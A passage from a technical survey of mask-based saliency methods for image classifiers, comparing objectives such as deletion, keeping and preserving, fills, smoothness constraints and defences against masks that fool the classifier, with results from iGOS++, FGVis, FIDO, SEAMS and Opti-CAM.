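The combined map is more complete, but it no longer shows whether one dog would have been enough. Finding that out requires fitting the objectives separately or testing the dogs one at a time.

iGOS++ goes further and fits two masks, one for deletion and one for keeping. Call their selected regions a and b. The final region u contains everything that either mask selects, because the method multiplies the masks' visible values. The loss is

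L = f(without a) − f(only b) + f(without u) − f(only u) + area(u) + roughness(u)

where f is the class score. Each mask has its own task, and their union has to do both. The roughness term is weaker where neighbouring pixels of the photograph differ in colour, so the mask can change sharply at the edge of an object but not in the middle of a uniform surface.

Khorram and colleagues tested the parts of this loss on a ResNet-50. The deletion score in the table is the average probability as pixels are removed from the image, from most to least salient. The insertion score is the average as they are added to a blurred image in the same order. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

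| Objective | Deletion, 224 × 224 | Insertion, 224 × 224 | Deletion, 28 × 28 | Insertion, 28 × 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion only (I-GOS) | 0.042 | 0.585 | 0.106 | 0.599 |
| Keeping only | 0.076 | 0.619 | 0.132 | 0.723 |
| One mask for both | 0.032 | 0.618 | 0.204 | 0.510 |
| iGOS++ | 0.033 | 0.726 | 0.093 | 0.728 |

Adding a keeping term predictably improves the insertion score, since the two measure nearly the same thing. More informatively, a single 28 × 28 mask fitted to both objectives did worse than one fitted to either alone, which suggests a problem with the optimisation rather than the aim. The final losses support this reading, since on 500 images iGOS++ reached a lower value of the simple combined loss than a fit that minimised that loss directly, at all four penalty settings.

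### Printed letters on chest X-rays

Khorram and colleagues also applied iGOS++ to a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into normal, pneumonia and COVID-19. They trained the classifier on 13,786 images. In a few cases the map highlighted the letter "R" printed on the film instead of the lungs.

They checked this in both directions. For one COVID-19 patient, restoring the top 6% of the pixels, mostly the letter, to a blurred copy of the X-ray made the classifier predict COVID-19 with 43% confidence. In other examples, removing the top 12% from the intact image changed the prediction. They then took fully blurred copies of several X-rays, which the classifier labeled normal, and restored only the printed text. The prediction changed to COVID-19, even for patients who had pneumonia. This check doesn't rely on the fitted mask, so it is strong evidence that the text alone could trigger the diagnosis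 in those images.

Khorram and colleagues next used a text detector to find the characters, painted over them in the training and validation images, and retrained the classifier. Recall for COVID-19, the share of actual cases it detected, rose from 91.9% to 94.5%, while precision stayed at about 95.7%. The classifier had evidently been using the printed text as a shortcut it didn't need.

### Explaining a written answer

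A vision-language model writes text answers to questions about an image, so it has no single class score to raise or lower. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) adapt iGOS++ to these models by building a score from the answer.

The model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many of them hardly depend on the picture. Asked who made a painting, one model named Leonardo da Vinci, and once it had written the first piece of "Leonardo", it could predict the rest of the name without seeing the image. To find the tokens that do depend on the picture, Xing and colleagues compute

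log P(token | image) − log P(token | blurred image)

and keep the tokens for which this difference exceeds a threshold, leaving out the first token of the answer. A token whose probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1 has a difference of 2.08, while one that falls from 0.99 to 0.97 has a difference of 0.02. The score f is the sum of the log-probabilities of the selected tokens on the composite. The fit raises f on the selected region and lowers it on the rest.

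The question and the earlier part of the original answer stay fixed throughout. The map therefore shows how strongly the picture supports the original answer. The model might produce a different answer if given only the masked picture.

Using logarithms also affects the balance between the two halves of the loss. Lowering a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 improves the loss by 2.3, as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1. Keeping evidence can raise the log-probability to at most zero, but deletion can lower it without limit, so the fit may use some of its area to make an already unlikely answer even less likely.

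Xing and colleagues use one mask instead of two, mainly for speed. The single mask took 7.4 seconds per example, while separate masks took 19.1 seconds and scored slightly better on most measures. To make the single mask easier to fit, they add an extra penalty on mask size that fades during the optimisation. They test only on questions where blurring the image clearly changes the answer's probability, because a saliency map would mean little for the others. This left 34% to 47% of the examples in three benchmarks.

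### Saliency as a Schedule

All the deletion and combined methods so far need an area weight. Singh and Namboodiri (2024), in *Saliency as a Schedule*, remove it by fitting a ranking of the pixels. Each pixel has one adjustable number r(u), which the method smooths over neighbouring pixels. A series of thresholds tₖ turns the numbers into masks of different sizes:

mₖ(u) = sigmoid(r(u) − tₖ)

A high threshold leaves only the top-ranked pixels visible, and a low one shows nearly everything. The method uses 20 masks and recomputes the thresholds at every step, so that the masks always cover 5%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the image. Each larger mask contains the smaller ones, unlike the separately fitted masks of extremal perturbations. The losses are sums over all sizes:

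- keeping: −Σₖ z(mₖ)
- deletion: Σₖ z(1 − mₖ)
- both: the sum of the two

A fit can't lower these losses by showing more of the image, because the mask sizes are fixed. It can only move useful pixels up the ranking, so that they appear in more masks. Giving every size equal weight is still a choice, and the finished ranking doesn't specify how much of the image is enough.

The choice of loss still matters in the two-dog example. Suppose each dog fills a quarter of the picture, the rest is background, and the fit uses four masks. If one dog is ranked first, the keeping scores are 5, 5, 5 and 5 wherever the second dog is ranked, so the second dog's position is arbitrary. With deletion, ranking the dogs first and second gives scores of 5, 0, 0 and 0, while ranking the second dog third gives 5, 5, 0 and 0. Deletion favours lower scores, so it places both dogs at the top.

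Singh and Namboodiri plotted the class score against mask size for one image during a keeping fit. As the fit progressed, the curve developed a hump, rising above the full image's score and then falling back to it as the mask grew. They explain that the small masks already include the relevant regions, so the larger ones can add only irrelevant regions. But irrelevant regions would leave the score unchanged, so the fall more likely comes from evidence against the class, like the cat in the four-region example, or from the blur.

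Another version matches the features inside the network:

L = Σₖ ‖F(x) − F(x′ₖ)‖²

where F is the output of a chosen layer and x′ₖ is the composite for mask k. This is a preserving objective, summed over all sizes. In a picture of a dog and a cat, the maps for earlier layers included both animals, while the map for the class logit concentrated on the dog. Singh and Namboodiri interpret this as the network narrowing its focus from layer to layer. Part of the change may come from the objective, because the class map raises one logit and the feature maps have to preserve information about everything in the picture.

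In tests on small images, the method did better than four gradient-based methods in 15 of 18 comparisons. Singh and Namboodiri compared it with iGOS++ and extremal perturbations only by showing example maps, so it is unclear whether a ranking beats a well-tuned mask.

### An early comparison with trained maskers

Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, compared objectives for training networks that produce masks in a single pass. They used these networks to explain a ResNet-50, which they either froze or continued to train on masked images. The keeping objective raised the class probability on the selected part of the image. For deletion, they tried one loss that lowered the class probability on the rest of the image and another that raised the entropy of the prediction, which is highest when the classifier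 assigns every class the same probability.

With a frozen classifier, both deletion losses did very badly when used alone, while keeping alone held up fairly well. Combining keeping with entropy gave the best results for frozen and retrained classifiers alike. The main measure was localisation error, the failure rate on the box test that Dabkowski and Gal had used:

| Deletion loss, combined with keeping | Frozen classifier | Retrained classifier |
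|---|---|---|
| Raise entropy | 35.7% | 33.4% |
| Lower class probability | 38.0% | 33.8% |

For the frozen classifier, the average mask value was 35.5% with the entropy loss and 11.6% with the class-probability loss. One plausible reason is that the class probability can fall as soon as another class scores higher, whereas high entropy requires hiding the evidence for every class. But Phang and colleagues also tuned the area weights separately for each loss, so the choice of loss may not explain the whole difference.

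Objectives whose maps cover the whole object tend to score better on localisation, even if the classifier needs only part of the object. Phang and colleagues themselves point out that the retrained versions look for regions that any classifier of this type might use, so they may be unsuitable for explaining one particular classifier.

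## Keeping the mask from fooling the classifier

To make an adversarial example, an attacker freezes the classifier, computes the slope of a class score with respect to each pixel, and uses that slope to adjust the pixels. Fitting a mask is nearly the same, but the mask can only move a pixel along the line between its original colour and the fill.

Even if a mask can only blend pixels toward the fill, tiny changes to it can add up to a large change in the logit. Suppose every pixel of a 224 × 224 photograph differs from the fill by 100 brightness levels, and changing one pixel by one level moves the logit by only 0.0001, up for some pixels and down for others. Lowering the mask from 1 to 0.98 at the half of the pixels where this helps changes each of those pixels by two levels. Together, they move the logit by about 25,000 × 2 × 0.0001 = 5, while the mask still shows 99% of the image on average.

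Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested an extreme case of this. They fitted masks to a completely black image, with a grey fill and no area penalty, to try to raise the score of each of 998 ImageNet classes in turn. They succeeded for every class on all four networks. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the evidence must have come from the pattern of the mask.

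### The maypole

Fong and Vedaldi ran into the problem with a photograph of a pole against the sky. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the pole as a maypole. They fitted a deletion mask that replaced pixels with a constant colour. The mask left the pole intact but created sharp patterns in the sky, and the network no longer recognised the picture. Taken at face value, the map would mean that the classifier recognises maypoles by the sky.

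This example used the same area and roughness weights as Fong and Vedaldi's standard method, so a roughness penalty of that strength was not enough by itself to keep the mask from fooling the classifier. Using several fills did not guarantee this either. A mask fitted with constant, noise and blur fills together had swirls along the rim of a cup, although the penalties there were ten times weaker. Fong and Vedaldi found blur the safest of the three fills, because constant colours and noise can more easily create sharp contrasts.

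### Which objective is most exposed?

A loss that raises the logit always decreases as an artefact gets stronger, while a preserving loss stops decreasing once the logit reaches its original score. But preserving can still give the worse map, as the four-region photograph shows. Suppose an artefact adds 5 to the dog logit and has an area penalty of 0.1. A fit that preserves the dog logit can use the artefact alone, for a total loss of 0.1 instead of the 1.0 for the face and grass, and its map then shows no dog. A fit that raises the logit adds the artefact to the face, body and grass, so its map is still mostly right.

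The fit that raises the target score keeps the real evidence only because the logit has no upper limit. If it raised the probability instead, the artefact alone would bring it to 0.993, and none of the three regions would add enough to offset its penalty of 0.5.

Preserving the original prediction has a clear advantage when the class is absent. Wagner and colleagues also fitted masks to 1,000 photographs, using for each one the class that the network considered least likely. When the loss raised that class's score, the network predicted the class from every masked photograph. An empty mask would normally have satisfied a loss that preserved the probability, because the original probability was close to zero. This protection disappears for a class with a substantial original probability. Preserving many outputs at once should make it harder for an artefact to satisfy the loss, since it has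 to match all of them.

Deletion seems more likely than raising the target score to produce masks that fool the classifier. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, compared the two and saw more artefacts with deletion, especially when the fill was a flat average colour. They suspect that deletion is easier because the target's probability falls if any of the other 999 classes rises. They judged the artefacts from example maps, but their explanation is plausible, and the maypole example is consistent with it.

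### Coarse and smooth masks

One defence is to limit how fine a pattern the mask can form. Fong and Vedaldi's enlarged and blurred 28 × 28 mask, for example, can't have sharp edges. Chang and colleagues compared several resolutions and found fewer artefacts in coarser masks, but chose 56 × 56 to keep some detail. Masks built from feature maps, as in Opti-CAM, are often coarser still, and Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues note that smaller feature maps give blurrier results.

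The loss of detail can matter. Wagner and colleagues looked for signs of diabetic eye disease, some only a few pixels wide. Their full-resolution masks located the smallest kind, red dots, in 86% of the images that had them, compared with 50% for an earlier method based on CAMs.

With a total-variation penalty, the exponent makes a large difference. Under Fong and Vedaldi's cubic version, a sharp step from 1 to 0 costs 1, but the same step spread over four cells costs 4 × 0.25³, or 0.06, so the penalty favours blurry edges. Cubing also makes faint textures almost free. If the 0.98 pattern from the start of this section is scattered at random, about 50,000 pairs of neighbours differ by 0.02. With a roughness weight of 0.01, the penalty for it is:

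| Differences | Penalty for the faint pattern |
|---|---|
| Absolute | 10 |
| Squared | 0.2 |
| Cubed | 0.004 |

At full resolution, the cubic penalty would therefore barely increase for a pattern that moves the logit by 5, so the coarse mask is needed as well. Making the penalty stronger causes other problems. Chang and colleagues found that a strong penalty erased real signal along with the artefacts, and Fong and Vedaldi attributed poor maps of very small objects to their area and roughness penalties.

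*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* avoids the roughness weight by building smoothness into the mask. The fit adjusts an auxiliary mask a, and the visible mask is

m(u) = max over v of k(u − v) · a(v)

where k is a bump with a height of 1 at its centre. On a line of five pixels, with a bump of 0.5, 1, 0.5, the auxiliary mask 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 becomes 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0. Ordinary smoothing would turn it into 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, and the pixel in the middle would no longer be fully visible. The paper proves that the resulting mask is never steeper than the bump. In practice, the program replaces the maximum with a weighted average that strongly favours the largest values, because a true maximum passes the gradient to only one position.

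The drawback is that the mask can't show anything much smaller than one bump. The proof limits only how steep the mask can be, so a smooth outline could still have a misleading shape.

### Random shifts and random masks

An adversarial pattern often depends on exact alignment with the image, so Fong and Vedaldi randomly shift the image by up to three pixels relative to the mask during the fit and minimise the average score. A broad region still covers mostly the same pixels after a shift, but a fine texture ends up on the wrong ones, as does a mask that correctly follows a wire two pixels wide.

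SEAMS applies random rotations (up to 25 degrees) and crops (down to a quarter of the area) to the finished composite, so the mask and the image move together. Trędowicz and colleagues added these transformations partly to stop the fit from exploiting the blurred fill. The transformations test whether a pattern still works when it moves within the classifier's input, but not whether it depends on the mask lining up exactly with the image. They can also penalise genuine evidence such as printed text, because half of the composites are mirrored.

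Chang and colleagues make the mask random. Their method, FIDO, adjusts each pixel's probability of staying visible and draws black-and-white masks from these probabilities at every step. A pixel at 0.98 is fully visible in about 49 masks out of 50 and hidden in the other, independently of its neighbours, so the fit can't rely on a delicate pattern of nearly visible pixels. With the same blur or noise fill, FIDO's maps had fewer artefacts than Fong and Vedaldi's. The random draws make the gradient noisy, and results were poor with fewer than four masks per step. Processing one image took about a minute.

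### Masks from a small coordinate network

*Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (Byra and Skibbe, 2025) replaces the grid of mask values with a small neural network. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and the desired mask area, and outputs the mask value at that pixel. The fit adjusts the network's weights to raise the class probability, with the same sorted-area penalty as extremal perturbations.

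The network has five hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 300,000 weights, several times the number of pixels. Any smoothness must therefore come from the kind of function such a network tends to learn and from the limited set of waves that encode its inputs. Byra and Skibbe still pass the output through a smoothing filter. A clearer benefit is that one network produces the masks for every area from 2.5% to 20%, so they grow more continuously than separately fitted masks.

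On 752 ImageNet images, an average of 68% of the mask lay inside the object's outline, compared with 63% for extremal perturbations. On a second dataset the figures were 44% and 46%, which is not a significant difference. Each network took about three minutes to train, and different starting weights sometimes led to masks that didn't overlap at all. Byra and Skibbe acknowledge that explaining one black box with another may reduce trust in the result.

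They also fitted several masks to the same image, penalising overlap with the earlier ones. For a boat, the fifth mask showed sky and water, which they interpret as context the classifier has learned. That may be right, but penalising masks that cover the boat again also makes artefacts more likely. By the third mask, the average share of the mask inside the object had fallen to 30%, which either learned context or artefacts could explain.

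### FGVis: limiting the activations

Wagner and colleagues' method, FGVis, has no smoothing at all. Each pixel even has a separate mask value for each colour channel. The restriction is inside the classifier. FGVis first runs the original image and stores the activation h₀ of every neuron. On the composite, the activation h should satisfy

0 ≤ h ≤ h₀

with the signs reversed if h₀ is negative. If an activation indicates that some feature is present at some place, the composite can weaken the features of the original image but can't add new ones. Over the maypole's empty sky, a detector for sharp edges would have an h₀ close to zero, so the fit couldn't profit from activating it.

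FGVis filters the gradient rather than forcing the activations into this range, because forcing them would change the classifier it is supposed to explain. Suppose a neuron's activation was 3 on the original image. If it is 2 on the composite, the gradient passes through the neuron as usual. If it is 3.2, FGVis sets that gradient to zero. The neuron then doesn't push the fit to strengthen the feature further or to weaken it, so a small excess can remain.

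With this filter, the least likely class appeared in 0.2% of the 1,000 photographs on VGG16 and in none on the other three networks. On the black image, the success rate fell from 100% to at most 0.1%.

When FGVis fits a mask to keep evidence, it uses a cross-entropy loss, which raises the target score. Its filter adds an upper limit taken from the original image, as a preserving objective does, but limits feature activations rather than the score. Suppose the dog logit is twice the fur activation minus the cat-whisker activation. If these activations are 3 and 2, the original logit is 4. Hiding the cat changes them to 3 and 0, both within their limits, and raises the logit to 6. FGVis can therefore still exceed the original score by hiding evidence against the class, but not by creating evidence for it. When the mask is fitted to delete evidence, the same filter discourages lowering the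 dog's probability by adding features of another class.

On the deletion test, where lower is better, FGVis scored 0.064 for a ResNet-50 and the best competitor scored 0.108. This is weak evidence against artefacts, because the fit and the test both replace pixels with grey, and a fine pattern that fooled the classifier in one could also fool it in the other. A check on colour is more convincing. The masks for school buses kept mostly yellow pixels, while those for minivans kept edges in no consistent colour. When Wagner and colleagues swapped the colour channels of whole photographs, 8% of the school buses kept their correct label, compared with 83% of the minivans.

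The method needs access to every layer of the classifier. It also assumes that an activation of zero carries no information, which is reasonable for the four convolutional networks tested but less obviously so for other designs. A fit runs for 500 steps, and FGVis may repeat it for up to 13 area weights.

### The choice of fill

An ideal fill would give the classifier no evidence for any class. Wagner and colleagues tested fills against this ideal by measuring the entropy of the classifier's output when the input was the fill alone. With 1,000 classes, the maximum entropy is 6.91 nats, which occurs when the classifier assigns every class the same probability.

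| Input | AlexNet | VGG16 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 6.90 | 6.31 | 4.08 | 5.09 |
| Weak noise | 5.11 | 5.59 | 4.62 | 4.56 |
| Strong noise | 2.61 | 4.38 | 4.67 | 4.07 |
| Strong blur | 4.56 | 4.83 | 4.09 | 3.22 |
| Original photographs | 1.73 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 0.67 |

No fill is neutral for every network. Grey is almost perfectly neutral for AlexNet but not for GoogLeNet, and AlexNet classifies strong noise as something fairly specific. A black fill also biases the map by colour, so a black dog tends to drop out while a white dog stands out, just as a grey wall drops out of a map fitted with a grey fill.

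Blur is the least neutral for ResNet-50, presumably because it leaves the broad colours and layout of the scene. Trędowicz and colleagues measured how much SEAMS masks depend on this. They fitted masks to preserve a class probability on a small vision transformer, using their usual fill of blur and distorted copies, and then computed the probability with the hidden part grey or blurred:

| Image | Grey fill | Blur fill |
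|---|---|---|
| Mean of ten images | 0.682 | 0.934 |
| Spaniel | 0.341 | 0.932 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 0.261 | 1.000 |
| Carousel | 0.967 | 0.968 |

The mask is the same in both columns. The carousel's visible pixels are enough with either fill, but the spaniel's are enough only with the blurred surroundings. Trędowicz and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifier's reliance on the blurred context, not to a fault in the optimisation. That's fair, but anyone who sees only the mask will credit the visible pixels with the whole 0.932.

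Chang and colleagues wanted composites that look like real photographs, so they filled the hidden part with a generative model. They ran FIDO with a raising loss and six fills on 50,000 images. The localisation error is the failure rate on the box test. The saliency metric is lower when the box is small and the classifier still recognises its contents. Lower values are better on both measures.

| Fill | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
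|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Inpainting network | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The inpainting network came last on one measure and first on the other. Its maps were compact, and Chang and colleagues point out that the maps needn't match the large boxes people draw around whole objects. When they removed random pixels, the two learned models restored the class probability best, so the regions may also be small because the generator supplies part of the evidence in a composite.

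*Inpainting Insights* (2026) shows how inpainting can undo a deletion. When some rose hips were removed from a photograph, an inpainting model called LaMa painted them back in from traces left at the edge of the mask. Widening the hidden area by a few pixels removed the traces, and the classifier's confidence then dropped significantly.

A generator also needs each pixel to be marked as either missing or present, so it doesn't combine well with a soft mask. When Chang and colleagues used the inpainting network in Fong and Vedaldi's method, the localisation error ranged from 57.5% to 90.2%, depending on the threshold for counting a pixel as hidden. FIDO, whose masks are already binary, had an error of 52.1% on the same images.

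### Checking a finished mask for artefacts

Running the classifier a few more times with an altered mask can expose many artefacts. One test hardens the mask by setting values above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0. This removes the faint 0.98 pattern, and the score returns to that of the original image. Another test shifts the mask by a few pixels. A region 60 pixels wide still covers 95% of its original content after a three-pixel shift, while a fine checkerboard shifted by one pixel becomes its inverse. For thin objects, the shift has to be smaller than the object.

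Changing the fill is just as easy. Fong and Vedaldi combined it with hardening on 5,000 images. They blurred their masks, made them binary at a range of thresholds, and applied them with constant, noise and blur fills. The class probability fell quickly with all three, although they had fitted the masks with blur alone. A mask that fails with a new fill isn't necessarily an artefact, as the spaniel shows. Running the classifier on the fill alone helps to tell how much of the score comes from the background.

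A more direct check, based on the black-image experiment, is to apply the finished mask to a plain image with the same fill. If the class still scores highly, the mask's shape is producing the score.

A second classifier can also help, because a pattern tuned to one network may not work on another. Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels from masks fitted on the small vision transformer and filled in the rest by interpolation. The average class probability was 58.8% on that network and 53.6% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network. Randomly scattered pixels reached 43.9% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, because interpolation can rebuild much of a picture from an even sample. The fitted masks' advantage over random pixels on that network was therefore about ten percentage points.

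## Which regions each objective keeps

A controlled test of the objectives on photographs would change only the output term and keep the images, classifier, form of mask, fill and area penalty the same. Such tests are hard to find. Most published evidence comes from comparisons of complete methods, which differ in much more than the objective.

### Experiments that change the loss

In the CartoonX comparison described earlier, Kolek and colleagues found that one loss that raises the target score and three that preserve the original prediction gave much the same maps. The result gives little evidence about logits or about images that leave the classifier unsure, where the four-region example suggests that the objectives differ most.

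Phang and colleagues compared keeping evidence with deleting it by training maskers with one objective at a time. Maskers trained to raise a frozen classifier's class probability scored best on the saliency metric, but that metric also rewards a high class probability inside the selected box. None of the losses compares the output with the original prediction, so the experiment can't show which regions an objective that preserves that prediction would have kept.

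*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) describes training the masker and the classifier together with five loss terms. One term rewards correct classification of the masked image, which resembles raising the target score, and another rewards consistency between embeddings, which resembles preserving the original prediction. Removing either term barely changed the masks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Removing the sparsity term, which is similar to an area penalty, made the masks almost uniformly white.

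These results don't show that only the area penalty matters, because removing one of the two output terms left the other in place, and either may be enough to keep the mask on the useful parts of the image. The classifier could also adapt to the masks it received, which a frozen classifier can't do.

### Why comparing methods doesn't settle it

Three of the main methods differ in almost every choice:

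| | Opti-CAM | Extremal perturbations | SEAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output term | raise the logit | raise the logit | preserve a chosen output |
| Form of the mask | blend of feature maps | smooth mask | one value per pixel |
| Fill | zeros | blur | blur and distorted copies |
| Area | no cost | fixed in advance | penalty on the budget |

Opti-CAM and extremal perturbations have the same objective, so a difference between their maps must come from something else. The energy pointing game measures the percentage of a map's total brightness that falls inside the object's box. Zhang and colleagues report 30.7% for Opti-CAM on VGG16 and 36.1% for extremal perturbations. For comparison, they report 28.5% for Fake-CAM, a dummy method whose map shows nearly the whole image.

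The gap is wider on the vision transformer ViT-B, where Torres Figueroa reports 28.7 for Opti-CAM, 35.3 for extremal perturbations and 28.6 for Fake-CAM. By this measure, Opti-CAM's maps favoured the object barely more than a map covering everything did. A likely reason is that Opti-CAM doesn't penalise the map's area. So raising the target score doesn't determine whether the map concentrates on the object.

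SEAMS did much better than two other fitted methods when Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top-ranked tenth of the pixels and filled in the rest by interpolation. On ViT-B/16, the target class had an average probability of 74.2% with SEAMS, 42.8% with iGOS++ and 23.7% with extremal perturbations. Computing time doesn't explain the gap, since extremal perturbations used as many passes through the network as SEAMS did, and iGOS++ used nearly as many.

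The order changed on the test that removes the top-ranked pixels first and averages the probability over the whole removal. Lower is better, and iGOS++ scored 27.4, SEAMS 39.7 and extremal perturbations 44.4. iGOS++ has a deletion term and SEAMS doesn't, so we would expect iGOS++ to beat SEAMS here if the objective matters. But extremal perturbations came last of the three on both tests, even though it optimises for keeping evidence, which the other test rewards. Its smooth masks, fixed areas and blurred fill probably account for some of that.

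### Inside and outside the object's box

Zhang and colleagues also cut each map in two along the box that people had drawn around the object. They ran VGG16 on ImageNet photographs masked with the whole map, with only the part inside the box, and with only the part outside it. The table gives the average drop, the percentage of the original class probability lost, with any rise counted as zero:

| Map | Whole map | Inside the box | Outside the box |
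|---|---|---|---|
| Opti-CAM | 1.4% | 62.5% | 34.8% |
| Score-CAM | 12.5% | 71.5% | 50.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 72.6% | 52.1% |
| Extremal perturbations | 43.8% | 81.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer-CAM | 49.2% | 84.2% | 74.4% |
| Fake-CAM | 0.5% | 67.2% | 44.1% |
| Photograph without a map | – | 67.2% | 44.0% |

In the Opti-CAM row, the part of the map that leaves out the object loses much less of the class probability than the part that shows it. A reader who saw only this row might conclude that raising the score had moved the map from the object to the background.

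The other rows show that this can't explain the order. All nine methods in the study lose more with the inside part, including Grad-CAM, which doesn't fit anything to the masked image. The plain photograph also loses more with the inside part, and it involves no saliency map. The pattern therefore comes from VGG16 and the photographs. Zhang and colleagues take it as evidence that the network uses the context as well as the object. Sicre concludes that explaining a classifier and locating an object are different tasks.

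The numbers may overstate the reliance on context, though. When everything outside the box is hidden, the image becomes a sharp-edged rectangle in a flat field, unlike anything in the training data. Hiding the object leaves a box-shaped hole that still shows the object's size and position.

The objective may have contributed to a second pattern in the table. A map can only dim the pixels it covers, yet both parts of the Opti-CAM map beat the corresponding undimmed part of the photograph, with 62.5% against 67.2% inside the box and 34.8% against 44.0% outside (lower is better). Every other method except the dummy Fake-CAM did worse than the undimmed parts. With the object completely hidden, the rest of the Opti-CAM map gave a higher class probability than the full photograph in 47.1% of images, compared with 16.3% for the undimmed background.

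A fit that raises the score should behave this way if it dims evidence against the class. It would also behave this way if the pattern of light and dark had itself become evidence for the class, and the study doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

Raising the score does not by itself explain Opti-CAM's low drops, because extremal perturbations also raise the logit and have some of the highest drops in the table. Multiplying the image by their whole map raises the probability above its original value in only 18.9% of images, against 92.5% for Opti-CAM. The test favours Opti-CAM because Opti-CAM optimises this same masked image. Sicre acknowledges that average drop and the related measures match Opti-CAM's objective. The test also removes the blurred background that extremal perturbations use, and may leave only a small part of the image visible.

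### SEAMS with different outputs to preserve

Trędowicz and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on a different choice. They kept everything in SEAMS the same except the output that the mask had to preserve. This can't show what raising would do, but it does isolate the effect of the output. The average budgets, as shares of the image, were:

| Preserved output | ViT-S/16 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Base |
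|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Image embedding | 8.6% | 11.3% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Patch tokens | 6.3% | 7.7% | 6.9% | 8.5% |

The class probability required the smallest region on all four networks. The embedding required more of the image than the patch tokens (the network's separate summaries of the parts of the image) on the two vision transformers (ViT), but far less than the tokens on the two convolutional networks (ConvNeXt).

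A model with a longer embedding doesn't always need a larger budget. Trędowicz and colleagues suggest that ViT-B needs a larger budget than ViT-S because its embedding has 768 numbers instead of 384, but 2.0% of the image was enough for ConvNeXt-Base, whose embedding has 1,024. The budget must also depend on what the numbers encode and how much of that survives in the blurred fill.

The masks also differed in how closely they preserved the original representation. On ViT-S, the masked image's embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.918 to the original, but the similarity for the patch tokens was only 0.689. The token masks were smaller partly because they matched the original less closely. Each average covers only ten images, so small differences between networks are weak evidence.

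In the example pictures, the masks for the class probability picked out distinctive details, those for the embedding covered the object compactly, and those for the tokens spread across it. The three sets ranked pixels almost equally well, so a ranking test can miss differences between objectives that are visible in the pictures. When Trędowicz and colleagues revealed the top-ranked pixels first on ViT-S, the average score was 0.822 for masks fitted to the class probability, 0.814 for the embedding and 0.789 for the tokens. The standard deviations between images were around 0.15 or more.

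### Several objects of the same class

DAVE, a gradient-based method for vision transformers, highlighted all the objects in scenes where SEAMS kept only one or a few, such as the baskets of strawberries. The comparison covered fourteen ImageNet photographs. Because DAVE measures sensitivity and does not fit a mask, the comparison does not show what SEAMS would have kept if its mask had been fitted to raise the target score.

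This example is inferred from the formulas and has not been tested by experiment. Suppose a picture has five strawberries, each either visible or hidden. Each visible strawberry adds 2 to the strawberry logit and carries a penalty of 0.01. The one competing class has a logit of 0.

| Output term | Strawberries kept | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the probability, (p − p₀)² | 2 | 4 | 0.982 |
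| Raise the probability, −p | 3 | 6 | 0.998 |
| Preserve the logit, (z − z₀)² | 5 | 10 | nearly 1 |
| Raise the logit, −z | 5 | 10 | nearly 1 |

Switching from preserving the prediction to raising the score adds one strawberry to the regions kept when the loss uses the probability, and none when it uses the logit. Switching from probability to logit makes a larger difference, because the probability levels off near 1. If SEAMS had raised the class probability in these scenes, it would probably still have left out most of the objects.

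Raising the logit would be more likely to bring back the other strawberries, but only if each one adds to the logit. If one strawberry gave the same logit as five, either objective would keep just one. The form of the mask could override these effects. An extremal perturbation has to fill a fixed area, which would probably include other strawberries. Opti-CAM can't easily separate one strawberry from the rest if the same feature maps respond to all of them.

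### Two classes in one picture

The sundae described earlier, with probabilities of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce", is a better example for finding a difference. When Trędowicz and colleagues preserved each probability in turn, the ice cream mask concentrated on the white scoop at the bottom of the glass, and the chocolate sauce mask on the brown drizzle over the top. A third mask, fitted to preserve the embedding, covered both areas and had a budget of 10.5%, more than three times the combined budget of the two class masks.

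Raising the ice cream score and then the chocolate sauce score should give two different masks, as preserving does, because each loss is specific to one class. The embedding isn't specific to either class, which explains why its mask had to cover both.

The two objectives should differ in how much of the scoop stays visible, though this too is inference. If the ice cream probability went from 0.47 to 1, a raising loss of −p would fall by another 0.53. At the SEAMS penalty of 2 per unit of budget, that drop could offset the penalty for showing up to 26.5% more of the image. The preserving loss would instead rise by 0.28, before adding the penalty for the extra area.

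The raising objective would therefore favor uncovering more of the scoop than the preserving fit does, and hiding any drizzle that made "chocolate sauce" more likely. The preserving fit could leave part of the scoop covered or some of the drizzle visible, because either would help keep the probability down at 0.47.

Running both fits on a few hundred pictures like this one, where two classes share the probability, would show how often the difference matters. Photographs of a single, obvious object are a poor choice for this test because the two probability losses are nearly the same for them.

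### The same loss on two networks

Trędowicz and colleagues also compared the masks for ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. They measured overlap as the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in either, counting a pixel if its mask value was above 0.5. To find out how much overlap to expect when masks differ only by chance, they repeated the fits on each network with five random seeds.

| Preserved output | ViT-S/16, different seeds | ConvNeXt-Tiny, different seeds | Between the networks |
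|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 0.617 | 0.601 | 0.127 |
| Image embedding | 0.619 | 0.593 | 0.128 |
| Patch tokens | 0.555 | 0.523 | 0.116 |

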